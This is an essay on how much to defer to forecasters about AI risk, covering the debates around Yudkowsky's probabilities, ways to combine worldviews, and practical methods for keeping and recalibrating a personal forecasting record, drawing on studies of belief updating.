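Some commenters gave Yudkowsky credit for drawing so many people into work on AI safety. Garfinkel thought this irrelevant to Yudkowsky's accuracy. He argued that if Yudkowsky had never published anything, and a freak magnetic storm had planted the same ideas in his readers' brains, Yudkowsky's beliefs would be exactly as accurate as they are now. One reply was that Yudkowsky did choose to publish, which shows that he could tell what was important. That is a fair answer, but his choice is evidence of good judgement about priorities and only weak evidence of good judgement about probabilities.

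Ngo and Garfinkel also disagreed about how much the probabilities matter. Ngo argued that if Yudkowsky's figures were twice as high as they should be, this would rarely change which research to fund, because other uncertainties are much larger. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered that an error of that size can change decisions by a factor of thousands.

Both can be right, because the effect depends on whether a project helps if Yudkowsky is right or if he is wrong. Suppose a funder lowers its probability of an AI catastrophe from 90% to 45%. A project that helps only in a catastrophe loses half its value. A project that helps only if there is no catastrophe, such as preventing a pandemic decades from now, becomes 5.5 times as valuable, because the chance that it will matter rises from 10% to 55%. Shah's own example was more extreme, because he had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky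 put the risk at 99.99%. Someone who believes that should value the second kind of project 1/5,000 as much as someone who thinks the risk is 50%. Other commenters guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was nearer 95%, which still makes a tenfold difference.

### Correcting a worldview and then using it

Ngo wanted people to correct Yudkowsky's worldview for overconfidence and then give the corrected version substantial weight. He illustrated this with a proposal to fund an organisation that would help Yudkowsky with his health so that he could do more research. Its value depends mainly on whether a few of Yudkowsky's central claims are true. Suppose Yudkowsky thinks that 90% likely and Ngo thinks it 10% likely. A funder who thinks Yudkowsky's probabilities are twice too high reduces his 90% to 45%. If the funder gives that figure 30% of the weight and Ngo's figure the other 70%, the result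 is

0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%

| How the funder treats Yudkowsky's view | Chance that the project pays off |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 10% |
| Halves his figure and gives it 30% weight | 20.5% |
| Leaves his figure alone and gives it 30% weight | 34% |
| Adopts it completely | 90% |

Ngo concluded that taking Yudkowsky seriously in this way doubles the estimated value of the project, a small change compared with the other uncertainties.

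Shah objected that it is strange to value a project this way, as worth a fixed amount if one side is right and nothing otherwise, because this leaves out how large the benefit might be. He compared it to choosing between giving poor families cash and treating children for intestinal worms. If supporters of the treatment are 70% sure of their case and you are 50% sure, your estimate of its value and theirs seem to differ by a factor of only 1.4. But the choice depends on how much the treatment achieves for the money compared with cash, and one might achieve many times more than the other.

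Ngo answered that he did not really want to combine probabilities. In *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (2022), he proposed instead that people who cannot merge several worldviews into one should work out what each recommends, then look for a compromise between the recommendations.

One of his examples shows what can go wrong when people average probabilities before multiplying them. Suppose you are considering applying to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. On one view, you have a 90% chance of getting in but only a 10% chance of being happy there. On another, you have a 10% chance of getting in and a 90% chance of being happy. On either view, the chance that you get in and are happy is 9%, so applying isn't worth much effort. If you average each probability separately, you get a 50% chance of admission and a 50% chance of happiness, which multiply to 25%, nearly three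 times the chance on either view.

Ngo suggests finding a compromise between worldviews by imagining a parliament. The more you trust a worldview, the more votes it gets, and its delegates use those votes on the decisions that matter most to them. Budgets are the simplest case, because each worldview can take a share of the money and spend it on its own priorities. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving says it faces this problem, because it finds several worldviews plausible and they disagree about which grants are outstanding.

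In this scheme, a worldview earns votes for the quality of its advice, and accurate forecasts are only a proxy for that. Someone might correctly forecast that computing power will drive AI progress but have no useful advice to give because he believes nobody can influence the future. Someone who never believes extreme claims will usually be right, but may miss the one opportunity that matters most. Conversely, someone who gives a new technology a 90% chance of arriving within ten years, when the right figure is 50%, may still be correct to recommend preparing for it. Ngo therefore gives more credit for unusual forecasts that were right in direction than for forecasts with exactly the right numbers.

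### Objections to the compromise

Advice is much harder to score than forecasts. Ngo acknowledges that if a worldview gives advice about a dozen careers and you follow only one, you learn nothing about the other eleven. But anyone can check forecasts about all twelve.

Shah and Ngo each rated several ways of deciding whom to listen to, giving rough marks out of ten for how well they thought each method would predict the value of a person's future advice. Their marks are in the second and third columns.

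| What to judge people by | Shah: link to useful advice | Ngo: link to useful advice | Shah: how easy to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their stated beliefs and probabilities | 3 | 2 for exact probabilities, 3 for the right direction | 5 |
| Whether their views fit together | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| How well their past advice would have worked | 7 | No mark given | 1 |

These are guesses, but they show that the two men were closer than they sounded. Shah agreed that nobody should calculate a Brier score to decide how far to defer, and Ngo accepted looking at past beliefs as long as people remembered that these were a proxy. They disagreed more about past advice. Ngo thought Yudkowsky's advice was easy to judge, since getting people to work on AI safety earlier was plainly good. Shah thought it was probably good, but wondered how many researchers Yudkowsky had put off with his manner, and how many would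 have taken up the subject without him.

Ngo expected the weights to matter less under a compromise, because each worldview's supporters would get their way on the decisions they cared about most and concede the rest. Shah also objected that supporters of nearly all worldviews want money and people's time, and bargaining does not create more of either. If a funder raises a worldview's share from 10% to 20%, its supporters get twice as much to spend, and somebody else gets less.

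A commenter on Ngo's post thought the approach was a step in the wrong direction because it takes advice from each worldview without examining the reasoning behind it. The commenter argued that most worldviews make strong claims about only a few things, so they rarely conflict. When they do, the commenter thought it better to ask why each claim has held up elsewhere and which one fails in the new case, and until then to accept that one of them is wrong without saying which. Ngo agreed that examining the reasoning is better when people have time, but he thought some worldviews conflict more widely. For example, an environmentalist who knows little about economics and a believer in free markets who knows little about ecology are each confident that the details will prove them right.

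Ngo's method also depends on the kind of evidence he criticised Garfinkel for using. A funder needs a reason to halve Yudkowsky's 90%, and the natural one would be that about 45% of the things he called 90% likely have happened. Yudkowsky has rarely given numbers, and only a few of his large claims have had time to come true or fail. He did better than most on the olympiad, where he gave an AI gold medal at least a 16% chance, but that one success is almost no help in deciding how to correct a forecast of 95%.

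### When the bold forecasters were right

Dylan Matthews, a former journalist, argues for more deference in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), based on an old success rather than the old errors Garfinkel used to argue for less. In 2015 Matthews went to an effective altruism conference expecting to hear about malaria nets, but most people wanted to talk about AI. He warned in Vox that speculation about a technology that did not exist was distracting a movement that could do a great deal for poor people and animals. He now says it is extremely obvious that he was wrong.

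Matthews had distrusted any argument that required a lot of imagination. He had also reasoned that if AI were so important, computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it. He has since concluded that such institutions are worse at prediction than he thought, or less interested in it, and he now trusts the people who worried about AI early "much, much more".

Matthews cites as evidence that these people bet their careers on AI becoming important. One of those he met, Chris Olah, later co-founded Anthropic. Matthews also cites recorded forecasts. Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford predicted most of the AI developments of 2025 very accurately, though they greatly underestimated how much companies would earn. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, which many people thought far too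 high. Matthews puts the likely total at $650 billion to $700 billion.

The forecasts are better evidence than the careers, but they do not clearly favour the people who worried early. In AI Digest's survey for 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate over the year than those who expected it later.

The careers have the same weakness as Garfinkel's list, because Matthews chose his example knowing how it had turned out. Suppose a community is either good at spotting important technologies or merely excitable, and a reader cannot tell which. If it is good, half of the technologies it gets excited about turn out to matter, and if it is excitable, one in twenty does. AI's success multiplies the odds that the community is good by 10. Each technology that excited it and came to nothing divides those odds by 1.9, so four failures would more than cancel the success.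 Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast is one possible failure. Matthews also mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists whose speculation went badly wrong. To know how far to trust the community, someone would have to list everything it was excited about in 2015 and earlier.

Matthews now works for Coefficient Giving, which funds work on AI risk. That does not make his argument wrong, and few writers examine their own mistakes in public, as he did.

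### Being right about progress and being right about danger

The early worriers Matthews discusses made at least two claims, that AI would become very powerful and that it might be catastrophic. Events have supported the first claim but have done much less to test the second.

The chance of an AI catastrophe depends partly on whether powerful AI arrives. Suppose that in 2015 someone gave powerful AI a 30% chance of arriving this century, and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it did. Her estimate of the overall risk was 3%. If she now gives its arrival a 90% chance, her estimate rises to 9%, although she has not changed her mind about how dangerous it would be. The early worriers' success in predicting AI progress is a good reason to raise the 30%, but a much weaker reason to raise the 10%, because AI would probably have improved just as fast whether or not it was going to be dangerous.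 In the eight-week debate on AI risk, the two sides nearly agreed about how capable AI would become by 2100, but their estimates of the chance of catastrophe differed by a factor of about 200.

The success also doesn't show which of the early worriers to believe about danger, since Matthews notes that they disagreed with one another then and still do. He does not ask readers to adopt anyone's probability. He is still sceptical about forecasts that the economy will grow by 30% a year, but he used to dismiss them and now listens. He compares this to how historians treated Edward Keenan, who argued that the Bolshevik Revolution mattered less to Russia than the collectivisation of farms that began in 1928. Historians might call Keenan crazy, but they would not call him a fool. This is close to Ngo's position that a record should help us decide which ideas to take seriously.

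In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj accepts that Matthews was wrong in 2015 and asks whether the people who were right did any good. People who feared AI helped invent the training method that turned language models into useful assistants. They also showed that larger models improve predictably, which made it less risky for companies to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on them. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, pushed for far larger models when he worked at OpenAI, while many colleagues were sceptical.

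henryaj contrasts this with Leo Szilard, who kept his idea for a nuclear chain reaction quiet and urged other physicists to do the same. Szilard pushed for an American bomb only when he came to believe that Germany was building one. Those who foresaw powerful AI, henryaj suggests, should have started with Szilard's first plan. The essay admits that all this might have happened anyway. Other critics of the early worriers doubt that they changed much in either direction, since companies had their own commercial reasons to make AI reliable.

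This objection does not affect the accuracy of anyone's forecasts, so on Garfinkel's approach it is irrelevant to how much we should believe the forecasters. On Ngo's approach it is the most important evidence there is, because it concerns how well their advice worked out. But to judge that, we would need to know what would have happened if they had kept quiet, and nobody does. The early worriers also gave conflicting advice. Some recommended secrecy, others warned the public, and others decided to build the technology first in the hope of building it safely. A reader who trusts them still has to choose between those policies.

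### Which decisions suit which approach

Garfinkel's advice is sound for someone who needs a single probability and cannot judge the arguments. Two clear misses show that a person's near-certainty should not be taken at face value, but we cannot use them to rank Yudkowsky against researchers whose early writings nobody has searched. Until somebody makes that comparison, treating him as one knowledgeable person among many is a sensible default. It is a poor default for a student deciding what to read, who should give originality more weight than calibration. She loses a few hours if a bold thinker turns out to be wrong, and may find an idea that cautious people would never have had.

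Ngo's compromise suits people who can divide their resources among worldviews. A foundation that places 20% of its trust in a worldview can give it 20% of the budget, provided that the worldview recommends something specific and that its projects do not undo those of other worldviews. The foundation also needs some evidence of how overconfident the worldview's supporters usually are, or its correction for their overconfidence will be arbitrary.

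Other decisions cannot be divided, such as whether a government should permit a dangerous experiment. If the experiment would be worth the risk at a 1% chance of disaster but not at 10%, the government needs to know which figure is closer to the truth, and the scientist who first noticed the danger may not be the best judge of that.

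## Keeping and using your own record

Ngo's plan to halve Yudkowsky's probabilities was guesswork, because Yudkowsky has made too few checkable forecasts for anyone to measure his overconfidence. You can measure your own, since you can write down as many forecasts as you like and see how they turn out.

### Writing forecasts down and settling them

Each forecast needs a wording that a stranger could settle, a probability, a settling date and your main reason. The probability should be a number, because, as Tetlock and colleagues point out, "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%. A few lines of such a record might look like this:

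| Written | Forecast | Probability | Settles | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The builder finishes the kitchen by 1 June | 90% | 1 June | He promised that date |
| 3 March | The landlord raises the rent by more than 5% this year | 30% | 31 December | Rises of 3% and 4% in the last two years |
| 10 March | The council approves the tram line by September | 75% | 30 September | The largest party supports it |

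It helps to put the settling dates in a calendar and record each outcome on the day. If you change your mind before then, the new forecast goes on its own line with the date and the reason, and the old line stays. Any condition that would void the forecast, such as a strike, should be in the record from the start. Most questions should settle within a few months. Five questions a week will give you about 250 results in a year. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* reports that the best forecasters treated forecasting as a skill that needs deliberate practice.

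Once you have a few dozen settled forecasts at one level of confidence, you can compare that level with how often you were right. If you said 90% forty times and 28 of the forecasts came true, you were right 70% of the time. Your average Brier score on them would be 0.25, the same as if you had said 50% every time.

The reasons behind your forecasts can show which ones need correcting. If 16 of the forty relied on a date somebody had promised you, and only seven of those came true while 21 of the other 24 did, your main fault is believing promised dates. You should then lower the forecasts that rely on them and leave the rest alone. But if you sort the misses in enough ways, some pattern will appear by chance, so you should check that it holds in the next batch.

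### Correcting the next forecast

If the misses have no common reason, you can correct all your probabilities at once. Subtracting 20 percentage points from each would not work, since it would turn 50% into 30% and 10% into less than nothing. It is better to work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, which are zero at 50% and equally far from zero at 90% and 10%. You divide the log-odds of what happened by the log-odds of what you said:

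multiplier = ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) ÷ ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) = 0.85 ÷ 2.20 ≈ 0.39

Then you multiply the log-odds of each new forecast by this number. An 80% forecast has odds of 4 to 1 and log-odds of 1.39, which shrink to 0.53, or odds of 1.7 to 1. The adjusted forecast is about 63%. Similarly, 95% becomes 76%, 20% becomes 37%, and 50% does not change.

You can also correct forecasts that are too cautious by pushing them towards 0% or 100%. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, describes doing this by multiplying the average log-odds of several forecasts by a constant. You need your own record to tell whether your forecasts should move towards these extremes or away from them.

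Shrinking your probabilities is unsafe in three situations.

**You have few forecasts.** If your 90% claims come true 90% of the time, you will get seven or fewer right out of ten about 7% of the time. The chance of getting 35 or fewer right out of 50 is less than one in ten thousand. According to *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019), confidence that a correction will help grows with the square root of the number of past forecasts, so doubling that confidence takes four times as many forecasts. With a short record, you can make a smaller correction by adding a starting guess, as in the earlier example of the commentator's reliability. If you count your initial trust in yourself as nine right claims out of ten, and then get seven out of ten real claims right, your estimate is 16 out of 20, or 80%. The multiplier is then 0.63, and a new 80% forecast becomes 71%.

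A correction learned on one subject can make your forecasts on a new one worse, because people can be overconfident about one subject and too cautious about another. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, forecasters expected too much progress in green technology and too little in AI. If they had lowered their forecasts of AI progress to correct for their error on green technology, those forecasts would have been even less accurate.

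**The event is very rare.** Multiplying the log-odds by 0.39 turns a chance of one in a million into about one in 200. Your record on 90% forecasts contains no information about such small probabilities, so a base rate is a much better guide.

You should also keep both the original number and the corrected one. Otherwise, once you instinctively make more cautious forecasts, you may still apply the old correction and end up too cautious.

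Even a perfect correction improves only calibration, not discrimination. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* describes a common hypothesis that calibration training improves calibration, while knowledge of a subject improves discrimination.

### Small and frequent revisions

How you revise your forecasts is also a sign of how good a forecaster you are. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) covers 515 people who forecast alone in the Good Judgment Project's four-year tournament. The 481 questions typically stayed open for about three months. The average person made two forecasts per question and changed the probability by 20 percentage points with each revision.

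The researchers randomly split each person's questions in half, then measured revising habits on one half and accuracy on the other. They divided people at the median by how often they revised and by how large their revisions were. The scores below are half the published ones, to match the scale used earlier.

| Revisions | People | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
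| Small and frequent | 164 | 0.146 | 0.001 | 0.147 |
| Large and frequent | 93 | 0.187 | 0.007 | 0.112 |
| Small and infrequent | 94 | 0.197 | 0.005 | 0.100 |
| Large and infrequent | 164 | 0.216 | 0.012 | 0.087 |

About 85% of the gap between the best and worst groups came from discrimination, which no shrinking of probabilities would have closed.

Making small changes and revising often seem to help for different reasons. People who made small changes were already more accurate in their first forecasts, so they had less to correct. People who revised often were no more accurate than others at first but were much more accurate by the end, and they also logged in more and read more news. Re-entering the same number was associated with slightly worse accuracy.

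The evidence doesn't support forcing yourself to revise in small steps. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts as if each change had been 30% smaller, the final forecasts became up to 4% less accurate. Making the changes 20% to 30% larger improved accuracy by only 0.3%. An hour of training on base rates, combining sources and revising forecasts, given to a random half of the volunteers, did help. Trained people made changes that were 12% smaller on average, although nobody had told them to, as Scientific American also explains. A good base rate probably improves the first forecast and leaves less to change.

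The link between small steps and accuracy was also weaker, and not statistically significant, on the minority of questions where something changed or timing did not matter. Atanasov and colleagues warn that the link may not hold where single events are decisive, as in drug trials. If a trial fails, the estimated probability that the drug will reach the market should fall sharply at once.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in experiments and in betting and financial markets. Writing down a likelihood ratio before changing a forecast is a useful check. If a news story is only 1.1 times as likely when the event is coming as when it is not, it should move a forecast from 50% to about 52%.

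### What the path of your beliefs can show

You can find some mistakes before any outcome is known by looking at how your probability has moved. Your possible future estimates must average out to today's, as in the debate on AI risk, but you can sometimes predict the direction of the next change. If you are 99% sure who won an election and are about to read the result, your estimate has a 99% chance of rising to 100% and a 1% chance of falling to zero, so the average is still 99%.

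You can use your record to check whether your first forecasts tend to be too high or too low. If your forecasts about late deliveries rise by ten percentage points on average between the first entry and the last one before the outcome, you are starting too low.

A second test is whether you revise your forecasts by the right amount. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) measure movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding the squares. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a sound forecaster, the average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty.

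The proof takes two lines. Let p be today's probability and q tomorrow's, which must equal p on average. Then

average of (q − p)² = average of q² − p²

p(1 − p) − average of q(1 − q) = average of q² − p²

and the two right-hand sides are the same. A forecaster who starts at 50% and ends up certain should therefore have an average total movement of 0.25, however the news arrives.

Suppose she starts at 50%, hears one piece of news that takes her to 75% or 25% with equal chances, and then learns the outcome. The first change adds 0.25² = 0.0625 to the sum of squared changes. Three times out of four the outcome agrees with the news, which adds another 0.0625, for a total of 0.125. One time in four it disagrees, which adds 0.75² = 0.5625, for a total of 0.625. The average total is 0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 0.625 = 0.25.

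A sound forecaster's movement on a single question can be far from the average, but very large movement is suspicious. Augenblick and Rabin show that if a sound forecaster starts at 50%, the sum of her squared changes will exceed 2.69 less than 5% of the time, and they think the true limit is nearer 1.3. Someone who swings between 30% and 70% adds 0.16 with each swing, so she passes 2.69 after 17 swings. She is probably reacting to each new article as if she had forgotten the previous ones.

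Little movement on a single question doesn't show that a forecaster updated too little. Suppose a politician will win unless he makes a serious blunder, and he has the same small chance of making one every day. If he never does, a sound forecaster's probability rises from 50% to certainty in tiny steps, so the total movement (the sum of the squared changes) is close to zero. You need many questions to reliably detect too much or too little movement. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin require a total movement of at least 3, which is what you would expect from about 12 settled questions that started at 50%, or 33 that started at 90%.

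They applied the test to 3,408 volunteers from the same tournament that Atanasov and colleagues studied, and found about 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. The habit lasted among people who made many forecasts, with a correlation of 0.71 between their excess movement in the first and second halves of a year. In Atanasov and colleagues' own version of the test, people who revised their forecasts in small steps moved them by close to the right amount, while people who revised in large steps moved them far too much.

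This seems to conflict with the finding that slightly larger changes would have helped. Both can be true if people change their forecasts too much in response to minor news and too little when the evidence becomes strong, as the work on weak and strong signals suggests.

A person can pass the test without skill. Someone who writes 50% and ignores all news until the outcome is known has a total movement of exactly 0.25.

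### When growing worry is reasonable

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has applied these rules to people who become more worried about AI with each new model. One rule, which limited the sceptics in the eight-week debate, is that someone who gives a disaster a 1% chance should see at most a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 10%.

Similarly, if you thought a particular event 80% likely and it happens, it can multiply your probability of anything else by at most 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. If someone thought an impressive new AI model was 80% likely to arrive and put the risk of catastrophe at 4%, the model's arrival alone can raise her estimate of that risk to at most 5%. If she jumps to 20%, either she learned something else or the 4% was wrong.

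Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%. He also gave a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then, which implied that if it did, he would be about 92% confident of avoiding one. When he imagined facing such machines, he realised he would be much more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his estimate.

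But worry can also grow predictably without any mistake. In an example Carlsmith credits to the AI researcher Katja Grace, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, you will see a sign saying so after a mile. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. There is an 80% chance that you will see no sign at that point, and your risk will then rise to 10%. You expect to become more worried, although you also expect to survive. The average of the two possible risks, weighted by their chances, is still 8%, because there is a 20% chance that you will see the sign and your risk will fall to zero.

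Someone who thinks powerful AI is likely and probably safe is in a similar position. She should expect to worry more as it approaches and to relax if it proves harmless. This pattern is justified only if she can't find out beforehand whether the AI is dangerous, and even then her worry should rise only a limited amount, just as the missing sign in the boat example could not raise your estimate from 8% to 50%.

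Carlsmith warns against using these rules to defend an old number. If you find that last year's estimate was careless, you should change it at once, even if you would have thought the change very unlikely when you made the estimate.

### Two people who revised in public

In 2009 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Yudkowsky in a recorded conversation that human-level AI might, for all he knew, take thousands of years. He said his "uncertainty was in the exponent", meaning that he did not know even the rough scale of the delay. He later wrote in *On being wrong about AI* that he should have taken much more seriously the possibility that AI would transform society within about a decade.

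Aaronson also offers a defence. He says that hardly anyone foresaw what happened, and that Yudkowsky himself expected a breakthrough idea instead of ever larger neural networks. Aaronson still knows no principle from which he could have predicted what happened. When he saw the evidence during the pandemic, he changed his mind and went to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

He thinks he went wrong by demanding proof only from people who predicted dramatic change. He concludes that people should never use ignorance as an excuse for assuming that everything will stay much the same. That conclusion follows from his error. If he had spread his probability evenly over the powers of ten between 10 and 10,000 years, he would have given human-level AI a one in three chance of arriving between 10 and 100 years later, and a 10% chance of arriving between 10 and 20 years later. Someone that uncertain had good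 reason to prepare for an early date.

Aaronson was also tempted to stop making predictions, but his error doesn't justify that, because without predictions he would have no way to find the next such error. He also didn't use the lesson to reach his 2% estimate for one classic scenario of AI killing everyone. He jokes that he took the geometric mean of about 50%, which his friends who worry about AI would consider sane, and about 0.1%, which his other friends would consider sane.

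The second person is Liam Robins, whom PodRocket's *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* (2025) describes as a mathematics student at George Washington University. In June 2025 he worked through the arguments about AI step by step and arrived at a 37.5% chance of doom. He thought this was far too high, so he multiplied it by three "Bayes factors": 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters thought the risk was tiny, and 0.6 because AI developers and officials seemed unworried. This gave him 3.38%, which he raised to 8% after revising the factors during a podcast debate with the host, Liron Shapira.

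In 2026 he abandoned the method. He dropped the first and third factors altogether and took a weighted average instead, with 60% of the weight on the superforecasters' latest median of 0.88% and 40% on his own new figure of 42.22%:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.4%

His own figure had hardly changed. With the old factors it would have given 3.8%, so nearly all of the rise came from the new method.

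Some of his reasons for the change are good. He had treated the silence of AI companies as reassuring, but many of their leaders and employees have since given warnings. Other reasons are weaker. He gave the superforecasters less weight partly because they had underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, which is weak evidence of how well they judge its dangers. He also dismissed the failed prophecies partly because nobody would be left to record a successful one, but Thomas has answered that argument convincingly.

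Robins does not mention two stronger objections to his old method. First, he multiplied a probability by his Bayes factors (likelihood ratios), when he should have multiplied the odds. Done correctly, the same three factors would have given 5.1%. Second, he had probably counted the same evidence more than once, because superforecasters know that earlier prophecies failed and that officials were calm. That would have justified dropping two of the factors.

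The new method is no better tested than the old one. Robins says that the 60% is largely arbitrary and that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale. Averaging the log-odds with the same weights gives about 4.9%, less than a third of his new figure. He made neither revision in response to a forecast that had turned out wrong, so he still has no evidence about which kind of average gives him more accurate forecasts. He could test this by recording his own probability and the superforecasters' for a hundred questions that will be resolved within the year, combining them both ways, and comparing the scores.
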